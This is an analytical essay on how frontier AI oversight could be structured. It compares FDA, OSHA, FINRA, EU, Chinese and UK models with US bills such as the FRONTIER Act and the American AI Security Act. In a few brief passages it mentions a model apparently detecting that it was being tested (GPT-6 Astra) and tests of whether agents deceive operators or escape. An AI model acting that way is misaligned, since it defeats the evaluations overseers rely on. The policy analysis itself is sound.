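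The default rule mattered a great deal in the FDA's best-known success. Under the 1938 law, a company could sell a medicine 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere. In 1962 Congress required the FDA to approve a medicine before it could be sold and made companies prove that their medicines worked.

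The agency has shown the weakness that the last section predicted for a body that both licenses and recalls products. It approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. A large trial soon suggested a higher risk of heart attacks, but the medicine stayed on sale until its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004. FDA scientists who monitored medicines after approval had little authority, because the office that had approved a medicine also decided what to do about later problems. In 2006 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government, recommended that the approving and monitoring offices share authority over safety action after approval, but it did not recommend a separate agency.

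The FDA's structure was only part of the Vioxx problem. The agency also couldn't force Merck to change the label, and negotiations over a warning took more than a year. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to require such changes and to order new studies. One remedy was therefore to give the combined body more legal power, and another was to give more say to the staff who had no approval decision to defend.

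Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees towards FDA reviews, and the FDA has committed to deadlines in return. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that medicines approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later than medicines approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, splitting the agency would not help unless the new licensing body also had more time or more reviewers.

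### Workplace safety and the cost of three bodies

American workplace safety is the most divided of these systems. Under a 1970 law, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) studies hazards and recommends limits. OSHA, in the Labor Department, writes binding rules and inspects workplaces. An employer who disputes a citation can appeal to the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, whose members do not work for the Labor Department. The division was a political compromise, because business groups did not trust the Labor Department to write the rules, inspect workplaces and also judge disputes.

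Because NIOSH is separate from OSHA, its scientists can advise OSHA without having to defend a rule in court, but OSHA doesn't have to act on their advice. In 1974 NIOSH recommended a limit of 50 micrograms per cubic metre of air for silica, a dust that scars the lungs. OSHA adopted that limit in 2016. The 42-year gap also had other causes, mainly the economic analysis and scientific evidence that courts and presidents require. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found in 2012 that OSHA's standards had taken more than seven years on average to issue. NIOSH's separation probably explains little of that delay, but it meant that the people surest of the danger could not issue the rule.

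The separate appeals body caused a more direct dispute, over who decides what a rule means. OSHA cited a steel company because its workers' respirators fitted badly. The review commission interpreted the regulation differently and threw out the citation. In *Martin v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1991), the Supreme Court held that courts should defer to the labor secretary's interpretation if it is reasonable, because the department that writes and enforces the rules has more experience with them. By then the system was 20 years old, and for much of that time employers had not known which agency's interpretation courts would follow.

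Appeals can also prolong a hazard. If an employer contests a citation in good faith, the period for correcting the problem generally doesn't begin until the appeal ends. The commission needs two of its three members to act. It lost that quorum in April 2023 and had no members two years later. A president and the Senate can leave an independent appeals body empty, and it can't protect anyone in that state, so a law on frontier models would have to specify what happens to a restriction during an appeal that nobody can hear.

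### Where the comparison with AI fails

Most older regulators supervise many more companies than a frontier AI regulator would. OSHA covers millions of workplaces, so no single employer has much effect on the agency's reputation or its supply of experts. Frontier AI is more like the market for large airliners, where Boeing is the only American manufacturer. A regulator with so few companies to learn from will depend on them for knowledge and staff, and refusing to approve one company's product will disrupt a large part of the market. The FAA's reliance on Boeing is therefore a better warning for AI than any example from workplace safety.

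AI models also change much faster than medicines or reactors. A medicine is the same molecule years after its approval, and a reactor can run for decades, but Ball objected that permission for one version of a model could soon mean little. Disputes between agencies are therefore more harmful for AI, because a delay that is tolerable for a respirator rule could outlast the model. An official who would rather not recall a model also has the easy excuse that a replacement is always about to arrive.

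The FDA can combine its powers more safely because outsiders broadly agree on how to measure whether a medicine works. If the agency accepts a bad trial, other scientists can explain what is wrong with it. Frontier AI is closer to nuclear power in 1971, when experts had a worrying result from a small experiment and couldn't say how well it applied to a full-size reactor. AI may be even harder to assess, because a model might detect that it is being tested, as UK AISI suspects GPT-6 Astra may have done. When measurements are this uncertain, officials have more room to interpret them to support what they have already decided.

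Secrecy may be the greatest difference between these industries and frontier AI. The NTSB publishes its evidence, the workplace commission publishes its decisions, and the FDA publishes many of its reviews, though not companies' trade secrets. Much of the discipline in these systems comes from outsiders who read the documents. Outsiders can't read classified results from tests of a model's hacking ability, and even a separate public body would need clearances and a legal right to the evidence. The AEC hid its cooling experiments from the committee that oversaw it, and its critics exposed the problem only after the news got out. An agency whose test results are state secrets could hide a similar failure for much longer.

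## Public agencies that test models themselves

American proposals for public testing differ on how secret the tester should be. OpenAI and Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would build on the Commerce Department, where CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Senator Warner would send new models to the NSA, which does most of its work in secret. Committee politics may explain part of the difference. Gottheimer is the top Democrat on the House subcommittee that oversees the NSA, and Warner is the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming House committee leaders are lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their jurisdictions.

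Any bill that hasn't become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so most sponsors will have to start again. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for mandatory rules on frontier models, but says their scope and timing are uncertain under divided government.

### Reviews that could not stop a release

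OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the day of Trump's June order, goes further than the order in one respect. It proposes that Congress make CAISI permanent and, once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity, require the most capable models to undergo its evaluation before public release. CAISI would test a model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but this would not be a licence, because the developer would still decide whether to release the model. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

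CAISI would also write standards for private assessors and certify them. This combination is less worrying because CAISI would never approve a model, so it would have no approval to defend. Its influence would come mainly from publicity, but OpenAI also wants federal agencies to stop using frontier systems without a recognised safety evaluation. A developer that took advantage of a missed deadline could therefore lose its government customers until somebody tested the model.

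The blueprint doesn't say who would decide that CAISI was ready. Hiring testers before requiring tests makes sense, but if Congress never funded enough testers, the scheme could stay voluntary indefinitely.

Warner's first bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, would start sooner. Introduced in the U.S. Senate in July, it would require a developer to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to a frontier model, including its trained parameters, at least 21 days before selling it. The NSA could then run the model on its own computers. Developers would not have to follow the advice it gave afterwards. The bill would not require the NSA to finish its tests, or even start them, before the 21 days ran out.

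A new board inside NIST would decide which abilities make a model dangerous enough to be designated frontier. Five agencies would choose members, and the commerce secretary would add outside experts, including some who work for AI developers. Members would have to disclose their financial ties and abstain from votes that would directly and materially benefit them or their employers. This rule would work well for votes on one company's model but less well for votes on a general threshold, since a change that affects every developer rarely has one obvious beneficiary.

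A developer that withheld a model would have seven days to withdraw it from sale and hand it over, and would then face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. A company that earns several million dollars a day from the model could afford the minimum fine. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes a bill by Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, that would require testing by the Energy Department and set a minimum fine of $1 million a day.

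Warner later introduced another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, with fellow Democrats Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. It provides for an AI Safety Board and 45 days of access to a model before release. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, blocked it. Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that Warner promised to keep pushing. One senator's objection can stop a bill from passing by unanimous consent, so the defeat doesn't show how many senators oppose the idea.

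Increasing the time from 21 days to 45 may matter less than having the tests ready, because a test like Zero Energy takes months to build. More time would help most when testers notice something strange and have to design a new experiment.

### Reviews that could stop a release

Gottheimer (2026), in *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, complained that the voluntary June order "lacks real teeth". On 10 November he and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would make the review compulsory. MeriTalk reports that the Commerce Department would write the regulations in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and others. Developers would then give the NSA each covered model and information about its training, safety tests and planned release. The NSA would have 30 days, and another 30 if needed, to look for abilities that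 could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A developer could generally release the model only after acting on the NSA's recommendations, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

This formally divides standard-setting from verification, but the NSA would help write the regulations, run the tests and attach conditions to the release. Unless the Commerce Department's regulations limited what the NSA could recommend, the agency could bargain for changes that no published standard required. The review would also apply after "substantial modifications", so much of the NSA's workload would depend on how that phrase was defined.

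Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. The FRONTIER Act would instead license private organisations to assess developers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Gottheimer's point about clearances is convincing for weapons tests and some hacking tests, but less so for tests of whether a model deceives its operators, where METR and Redwood did useful work at OpenAI without classified information.

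In September the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, was negotiating a broader bill with Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. It would give developers a legal duty to take reasonable precautions against catastrophic harm. The commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was doing so and send government auditors to test its products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The government could also block some unsafe models. The senators had published no text and still disagreed about who should run the tests, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

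They were also still discussing the role of the federal courts, which could determine how effective the power to block would be. If the government had to persuade a judge first, a company might launch its model in the meantime, and a ruling for the government could come too late. If the government could act first and leave the company to sue, the model would stay off the market while the case continued, which could hurt the company even if it eventually won.

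Cantwell was not part of those talks, but she is in line to chair the Commerce Committee when the Democrats take over. In October she released a framework that would have NIST set the standards, including for open-weight models. Government and private testers would examine models continuously, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). A committee aide suggested that national security experts could test whether a model can help design a weapon, and private testers could test whether agents deceive their operators or escape. This division is sensible because it gives classified work only to people who need classified information.

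MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* adds that independent auditors would verify compliance with federal safeguards before a covered model's release. The framework doesn't specify what would happen if an audit found a problem or finished late. The aide left enforcement to later negotiations, though civil or criminal penalties are possible. Continuous testing also makes a deadline harder to set, because the testing has no obvious end.

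The strictest of these designs comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group. In a September 2026 letter, ARI (2026) and allies including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies asked the Senate to let the government, rather than companies, set binding safety standards. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* describes how this might work for developers that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each would publish a safety framework, as most large developers already do, but a federal regulator would set the minimum requirements for every framework. The regulator could tighten those requirements at each review but never accept a lower margin of safety than before.

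ARI distinguishes compliance assurance, which is checking whether a company follows its own framework, from adequacy assurance, which is checking whether the framework is good enough. Government examiners would do both at first. Accredited private firms might later share the compliance work, but the government would always judge adequacy. The examiners would include a standing team for each developer, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, and would look at models in internal use as well as those on sale. A standing team would be more likely than a 30-day reviewer to notice a badly isolated test environment. It would also get to know the company's staff well, so ARI would rotate the examiners and restrict moves between the government and the companies they examine.

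ARI has no fixed view on whether one agency or several should hold these functions. It is much firmer about its default rule, under which a dispute between the regulator and a developer over whether a safeguard is adequate would halt development or release until it was settled.

| Design | Who sets the standard | Who tests | Who can stop a release | What happens if there is no timely answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
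| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | CAISI, and private assessors it certifies | Only the developer | The developer may release |
| Warner's July bill | A board in NIST defines the frontier and writes voluntary practices | NSA | Only the developer, once the NSA has had 21 days' access | The developer may release |
| American AI Security Act | Commerce Department, with the NSA and others | NSA | NSA, through its recommendations | The developer may release |
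| Senate negotiators' draft | Undecided beyond a duty of care | Commerce Department auditors; wider role disputed | The government, with a role for the courts | Undecided |
| Cantwell's framework | NIST | Government and private testers | Undecided | Undecided |
| ARI's blueprint | A federal regulator | Government examiners, later with private firms | The government, subject to the courts | A dispute over safeguards halts the release |

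### When the reviewer is late

A default rule matters mainly when an agency misses its deadlines. Suppose an agency can complete 12 reviews a year and developers submit 20 models. If a missed deadline counts as permission, eight models, or 40%, go on sale without a finished review. If developers have to wait, eight models are in the queue by the end of the year, and the newest will wait about eight months, which is longer than the period in which it might have earned most of its money.

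An agency with a formal veto can restrain companies less than a better-staffed agency without one. Under the American AI Security Act, an overstretched NSA would lose its power to hold back a model after 60 days. A well-staffed CAISI could never stop a release under OpenAI's blueprint, but it could publish any damaging findings before launch, and few companies would want to explain to customers why they had ignored them.

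The deadline would also change how the NSA behaved. If a review were unfinished on day 59, officials could let the model proceed or quickly recommend broad restrictions as a precaution. A cautious official might well recommend the restrictions, which would meet the deadline without answering the review's question. The NSA could also try to restart the clock by declaring a developer's submission incomplete, as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide. That turned out very well, but the same tactic would let an agency hold a harmless model indefinitely. A statute should define a complete submission and specify who decides whether a submission meets that definition.

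ARI's rule protects the public better when the examiners are right and the company is stalling, but the blueprint sets no time limit for an ordinary dispute about a safeguard. Frontier testing produces many results that competent people interpret differently, so an examiner could stop a release for months over a real but unimportant disagreement. A legislature could reduce both dangers by making the default depend on a quick early screen. A model that passed could go on sale if the full review was late, while one that failed would have to wait or go only to vetted customers.

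### How many reviews CAISI could do

CAISI has no secure legal basis and little money. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* points out that Congress has never formally authorised it, so a commerce secretary could rename and redirect it again, as happened in 2025. The House draft would make it permanent and authorise $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, compared with its present budget of $15 million. Congress would still have to provide the money through a separate spending law.

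In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic alone introduced GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Fable. If all five companies with CAISI agreements averaged four models a year that needed a review, CAISI would have 20 reviews a year. Its whole budget would come to $750,000 per model, even if it spent nothing on writing standards, certifying assessors or building new tests. With a budget of $100 million a year, it would have $5 million per model.

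The budget also limits how many people CAISI can employ. If it spent half of the $15 million on staff at $250,000 each, it could employ 30 people. With twenty 30-day reviews a year, one or two would be in progress on an average day, which 30 people could perhaps manage. But companies often launch models within days of one another to avoid being upstaged. If four models arrived in the same fortnight, each would get seven or eight people, and nobody would be left to investigate an incident or help write a standard. Under the same assumptions, the higher budget would pay for 200 people.

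These estimates support OpenAI's proposal to add duties gradually. They are also a reason to be wary of any plan that gives CAISI new legal duties without funding, because CAISI would let a model through each time it missed a deadline. The NSA is far larger and already has classified computers, but it would have to take its AI specialists away from intelligence work, and outsiders would find it harder to tell whether it had assigned enough of them.

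### The European AI Office

The European Union has already put most of the powers in one body, the European Commission, which is the EU's executive and includes the AI Office. The Commission designates the models that pose systemic risk, starting from the presumption based on computing power, and can change the threshold. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's sale or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

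Several bodies helped set the standard. The AI Act describes developers' duties in general terms, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 fills in the details. The AI Office organised the drafting, independent experts chaired the working groups, and nearly a thousand companies, academics and campaign groups could comment on the drafts. The Commission and the member states then accepted the code as an adequate way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show the Commission that it meets the law in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the full code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

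Under that chapter, each developer writes its own framework, which defines levels of risk and explains which ones the developer considers acceptable. The developer tests the model, usually brings in outside evaluators as well, and sends the AI Office a report, normally before the model goes on sale. It can release the model without waiting for a reply, and the office's strongest powers apply after release. Developers that had models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply, so some older models are not yet subject to full enforcement.

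The European system shows that a public body can get a detailed standard from an industry without letting the industry write it alone. It also has two of the conflicts of interest that caused trouble elsewhere. The AI Office both promotes and regulates European AI, as the AEC did with nuclear power, although the Office has no models of its own to protect. The Commission also helped produce the code and declared it adequate, so if a developer followed the code and its model still caused serious harm, the officials investigating would also be examining their own institution's work.

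The law provides some outside checks. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, and developers can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's Court of Justice. The enforcement powers are only a few months old, so it is too early to know whether the Commission would withdraw a popular American model. Doing so would anger European customers and probably the US government. The Commission's technical capacity is also unproven. In 2025 the AI Office had more than 125 employees, only some of whom worked on model safety, and it offered outside firms contracts worth about €9 million to help build and run tests.

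### China's filing system

China is the clearest example of a country that requires a licence before release. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service able to influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The company can't lawfully launch the service until the CAC accepts the filing. The company carries out the assessment itself or hires someone else to do it. The CAC's provincial branch then checks the documents and tests the model before the national office decides. The 2023 rules set no deadline for the decision, so in practice the company has to wait until the CAC makes one.

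A technical committee called TC260 writes the detailed standard. It belongs to China's national standards system, and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei take part in its work, but CAC officials have led it. The regulator, which makes the final decision on the licence, therefore also strongly influences the tests. In February 2024 the committee published requirements that listed 31 risks and told companies to prepare at least 2,000 test questions. In a sample of 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the model's answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, and no more than 5% of a set that it was supposed to answer. A similar national standard took effect in November 2025.

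These numbers are clear, unlike the secret American threshold, so a developer can rehearse the whole assessment before applying. The limit on unnecessary refusals stops developers from passing with a model that answers almost nothing. The system can also handle many applications. By the end of March 2025, the CAC had accepted 346 services, far more than any American proposal would cover.

But the list of risks begins with political content, such as calls to overthrow the socialist system, and then covers discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of personal rights. It includes little about whether a model can break into a network or help make a pathogen. Designation also depends on a service's influence over the public rather than on the model's abilities. A company that uses a dangerous model only internally doesn't need to file. This is the strongest evidence that whoever controls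 both the tests and market access can decide what "safe" means, although a one-party state would probably impose its political priorities however it arranged its agencies.

The system offers little evidence of how well a licensing body would handle catastrophic risks. The CAC publishes the services it has accepted but not those it has rejected, so outsiders can't estimate how often it rejects a model or whether its rejections were justified. They also can't easily tell how readily it reverses its decisions. An official who had approved a chatbot that later gave a forbidden answer could order a correction without much embarrassment, but would find it much harder to admit that an approved model had helped somebody build a weapon.

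### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) writes and runs its own tests and publishes some of the results, but it can't demand access to a model, block its sale or order a company to fix it. The British government founded it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In 2025 it had an annual budget of about £66 million, nearly six times CAISI's, and more than 100 technical staff. By the end of that year it had tested over 30 models.

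Writing and running its own tests has helped the institute catch flaws in its work. It also had little reason to play down its findings on GPT-6 Astra, since it had never declared the model safe. But its accident in July shows a weakness of this arrangement. The institute designed the unsafe experiment, ran it and published the first account of what went wrong, and no outside inspector had to approve the setup beforehand.

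Companies have good reasons to cooperate with the institute, which finds flaws they would rather fix before launch and can draw on the knowledge of British intelligence agencies. But Google confirmed in 2025 that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing it to the public. Google had broken no British rule, and the institute could do nothing about it.

The institute's department also wants AI companies to invest in Britain, and the government signed cooperation agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. There is no sign that these interests have softened a test result, and the Astra findings suggest they have not. The institute would find it harder to stay impartial if a result gave a company good reason to cancel a major launch, because it depends on developers' goodwill as much as CAISI does.

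## Private testers under public supervision

A government that can't hire enough testers could let private organisations do the work and supervise them. American plans include two kinds of organisation. A self-regulatory organisation is an industry-funded body that regulates its members under a public supervisor, as FINRA does for stockbrokers. A licensed verifier, which American bills call an independent verification organisation (IVO), is one of several private bodies that the government authorises to assess developers. The self-regulatory organisation would have more power, because it could write binding rules and punish companies that broke them.

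### How FINRA works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit corporation that oversees more than 3,000 American brokerages. Congress authorised bodies of this kind in 1938, and FINRA took its present form in 2007. A brokerage that deals with the public generally has to belong, so a firm that dislikes the rules can't leave and keep trading.

FINRA writes the rules, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, has to approve most of them. The SEC publishes each proposal for comment and normally has 45 days to approve it, reject it or begin a longer review. If it misses the deadline, the proposal counts as approved. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules on its own initiative.

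FINRA's examiners inspect the brokerages, and its enforcement staff bring charges before a hearing panel, which usually includes people from the industry. The panel can fine, suspend or expel a firm. The firm can appeal to a committee within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal appeals court.

Members' fees pay for most of this, and FINRA takes in more than $1 billion a year. Its by-laws require the board to have more public governors than industry governors, and member firms elect seven of the industry governors. FINRA sets standards, checks compliance and can put a firm out of business, but a government agency can overrule it at nearly every stage.

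### A FINRA with five members

The White House was reviewing a plan of this kind in July 2026, but the accord Trump signed in September did not create a common body.

The best reason to copy FINRA is money. A body funded by AI developers at a tenth of FINRA's revenue would have nearly seven times CAISI's budget. It could also avoid the limits on pay and procurement that hold back a government tester.

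The usual objection is that a body will go easy on the companies that fund it. FINRA is partly protected because its fees are compulsory and no single brokerage provides much of its budget. A body for frontier AI might have five main contributors. If each paid an equal share and one left during the voluntary phase that Hassabis proposes, the body would lose a fifth of its income. A compulsory levy from the first day, at a rate fixed by law, would remove most of that threat.

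A majority of independent board members would help less than it does at FINRA. Thousands of people understand brokerage without working for a brokerage, but many of the people who understand frontier models work for a developer, used to work for one or hold shares in one. Strict independence rules might force the board to rely on the companies' representatives to explain technical questions, while under loose rules some of the independent members would have a financial interest in the result.

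FINRA also gets much of its information from complaints by customers who have lost money. Victims of an AI-assisted attack often couldn't make such complaints, so a FINRA for AI would have to find more problems itself.

The hardest part of the FINRA model to copy would be supervision by the SEC, which has several thousand staff and decades of experience with the industry. CAISI might have 30 people. If Congress copied the deadline rule as well, an AI body's new pass mark could take effect because nobody in government had time to read the proposal. The companies would then have written their own standard with the government's formal approval. A longer deadline, or a rule that unanswered proposals are rejected, would prevent this, but it would also slow corrections to a bad test.

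### When a private body can punish

The Constitution limits how much government power Congress can give a private organisation. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body can help a public agency regulate as long as the agency keeps control. *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* concerns how much control the agency must keep.

In 2022, a FINRA hearing panel ordered the expulsion of Alpine, a small brokerage in Salt Lake City, over its treatment of customers and told it to stop that conduct. Alpine appealed, which suspended the expulsion. FINRA then accused Alpine of more than 35,000 violations of the order to stop. It began a faster proceeding, in which expulsion could take effect before the SEC had reviewed the case, and Alpine sued.

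In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington held that Alpine was likely to win on this point, because expulsion would shut the firm out of the industry at once and a later SEC decision in its favour might come too late. The court therefore barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for seeking review had run out. It let the rest of the proceeding continue and did not decide whether FINRA as a whole was constitutional. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal.

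Under the ruling, a private body could write AI tests, run them and publish the results, and it could probably impose modest penalties that a public agency could later reverse. Its legal position would be much weaker if it could keep a model off the market by itself. A developer could argue, as Alpine did, that a successful appeal would come too late to repair the damage.

A law that lets a private body regulate frontier AI could face the kind of legal challenges that arose in horse racing. In 2020 Congress gave a private authority power to regulate the sport under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). A federal appeals court struck down the arrangement in 2022 because the FTC could not change the authority's rules, and Congress quickly gave the FTC that power. By 2024 appeals courts disagreed about whether the authority could enforce the rules. An AI statute would be more likely to survive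 in court if a public official could rewrite the private body's tests and had to approve any serious penalty before it took effect. But the system would then lose some of the speed that was supposed to justify using a private body.

### A market for regulators

The licensed verifier comes from an idea called regulatory markets, which Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out in *Regulatory Markets: The Future of AI Governance* (2023). In their scheme, a government sets a target, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and licenses private regulators that can show they are able to meet it. Each company must buy regulation from a licensed regulator of its choice. The regulators write their own detailed requirements and compete to find methods that work well and cost little. A regulator whose clients miss the government's target can lose its licence.

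This approach is attractive because nobody in government has to know in advance which test is best. Andrew Freedman, whose organisation promotes it, said in a Fathom statement (2026) that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work". Having several verifiers would also make it less likely that every AI model passed the same faulty test. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Fathom op-ed in the Washington Examiner, compares the verifier's work to a crash test rather than an audit of whether a company kept its word.

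The theory works best for harms that are common enough to count. If self-driving cars overseen by one regulator have twice as many accidents as those overseen by another, the government will soon notice. Catastrophes are too rare for this. Suppose a developer under a good verifier has a 0.1% chance of causing one each year, and a developer under a bad verifier has a 1% chance. The second developer would still have about a 95% chance of getting through five years without one. The government would have to judge the two verifiers by the quality of their work, which requires some of the expertise it hoped to get from the market.

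### Which companies the FRONTIER Act covers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft they released in June and later split into 11 bills. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December.

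The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers. Each higher tier includes the duties of the tiers below it. The money thresholds apply to the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | None, but it must publish a report on each new model |
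| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | A yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |

Probably only about five companies are in the top tier. A company has to meet both money thresholds to be included, so one that spent $12 billion on development but earned only $4 billion would not need an IVO, however dangerous its models were. The government could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. As training gets cheaper, a developer could therefore build a model as capable as today's best and stay in a lower tier.

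The IVO would have a harder and more useful job than the yearly auditor, because it would judge whether the framework itself was good enough. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the IVOs. Each applicant would submit a plan describing its benchmarks and methods, how it would update them, how it would correct deficiencies and who would do the work. To grant a license, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate. Expert panels would advise on particular risks.

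The Under Secretary would write minimum requirements for companies' frameworks and for the assessments, and the IVOs would choose most of the tests. Splitting the power to set standards in this way would reduce the risk that one body's choice of test governs the whole market, but a company could pick the IVO whose tests suited its models.

### What a verifier could see and do

An IVO would examine a company's safety framework, management, monitoring and safeguards. It would also examine models that the company used only internally, which schemes that begin at release do not cover. The company would have to give the IVO timely access to the staff, systems and unredacted records that it reasonably needed. The company could impose only narrow security rules to protect trade secrets, and the IVO would have to describe any serious limit on its access in its report. If a company refused access,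 the attorney general could seek a fine of up to $1 million a day.

The IVO would report at least every six months, sending each report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time. This is one of the bill's better features, because the company could not soften a draft before the government saw it. The company would have 14 days to say how it would respond, and the IVO would then have seven days to say whether the planned response was adequate. The public would get a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days after the company received the report.

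The IVO would mainly judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines that risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute in one of several ways, such as helping to make a weapon. According to the Fathom op-ed, the June draft had CAISI decide what risk was acceptable, together with the White House science office, security agencies and outside experts. The July bill instead leaves each IVO to apply a general formula.

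That formula is hard to apply because no existing test can tell a 2% chance of catastrophe from a 5% chance. Suppose a model will produce $40 billion in benefits and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The expected loss is $20 billion at a 2% chance, so the model passes, but $50 billion at 5%, so it fails. Two honest IVOs could therefore reach opposite conclusions. The formula also favours the most profitable models, even though the people who benefit may not be those at risk.

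An IVO could recommend changes but not order them. The bill would fine a company for failing to hire an IVO, refusing access or missing a report, but it lists no fine for rejecting the IVO's advice. The Under Secretary could specify by regulation when a company must take corrective action, though the bill leaves the details open. Fathom welcomed the bill but wanted the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

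If an IVO decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the commerce secretary as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. Only the secretary could then issue an emergency order, which fits the reasoning in *Alpine*. However, the 72 hours would begin when the IVO reached its conclusion, not when it first saw the evidence. An IVO reluctant to upset a client could delay that conclusion by asking for another round of tests. Even an honest IVO that used the full 72 hours would have reported the attack on Hugging Face at about its peak.

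### Who chooses the verifier

Under the July bill, the company would "retain" its own IVO and presumably pay it, though the section on IVOs doesn't say who would pay. The bill has clearer financial rules for the less important yearly audit. A company can't make an auditor's fee depend on the result, and neither party can have a financial interest in the other. For IVOs, the bill leaves conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's regulations, and it doesn't expressly stop a company from replacing an IVO after a critical report.

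The bill would also protect IVOs from most lawsuits. If a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and they would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is reasonable, since few firms would accept the work if one mistake could bankrupt them. But the bill would leave the loss of a licence as almost the only serious penalty for careless work.

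The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if the IVO lost its independence, its methods became obsolete or the models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough. In the last case, the IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the company failed to carry out. That rule would give an IVO a strong reason to document the problems it finds. It might also encourage an IVO to list every conceivable problem and leave the Under Secretary to work out which ones mattered.

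Verifiers would miss some problems because nobody told them where to look. An employee who knew that a company had hidden a bad test result would help an IVO more than another month of testing. The June draft included protections for employees who report wrongdoing, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the July bill gave whistleblowers no way to report a violation.

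### An office in one sentence

The July bill gives the Under Secretary many duties and almost no means of carrying them out. A single sentence in the bill's definitions creates the post and has the commerce secretary appoint its holder. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to write rules on safety frameworks, on the licensing of IVOs and on which changes to a model or framework count as significant. The office would also have to set up a system for receiving incident reports and review every report developers sent.

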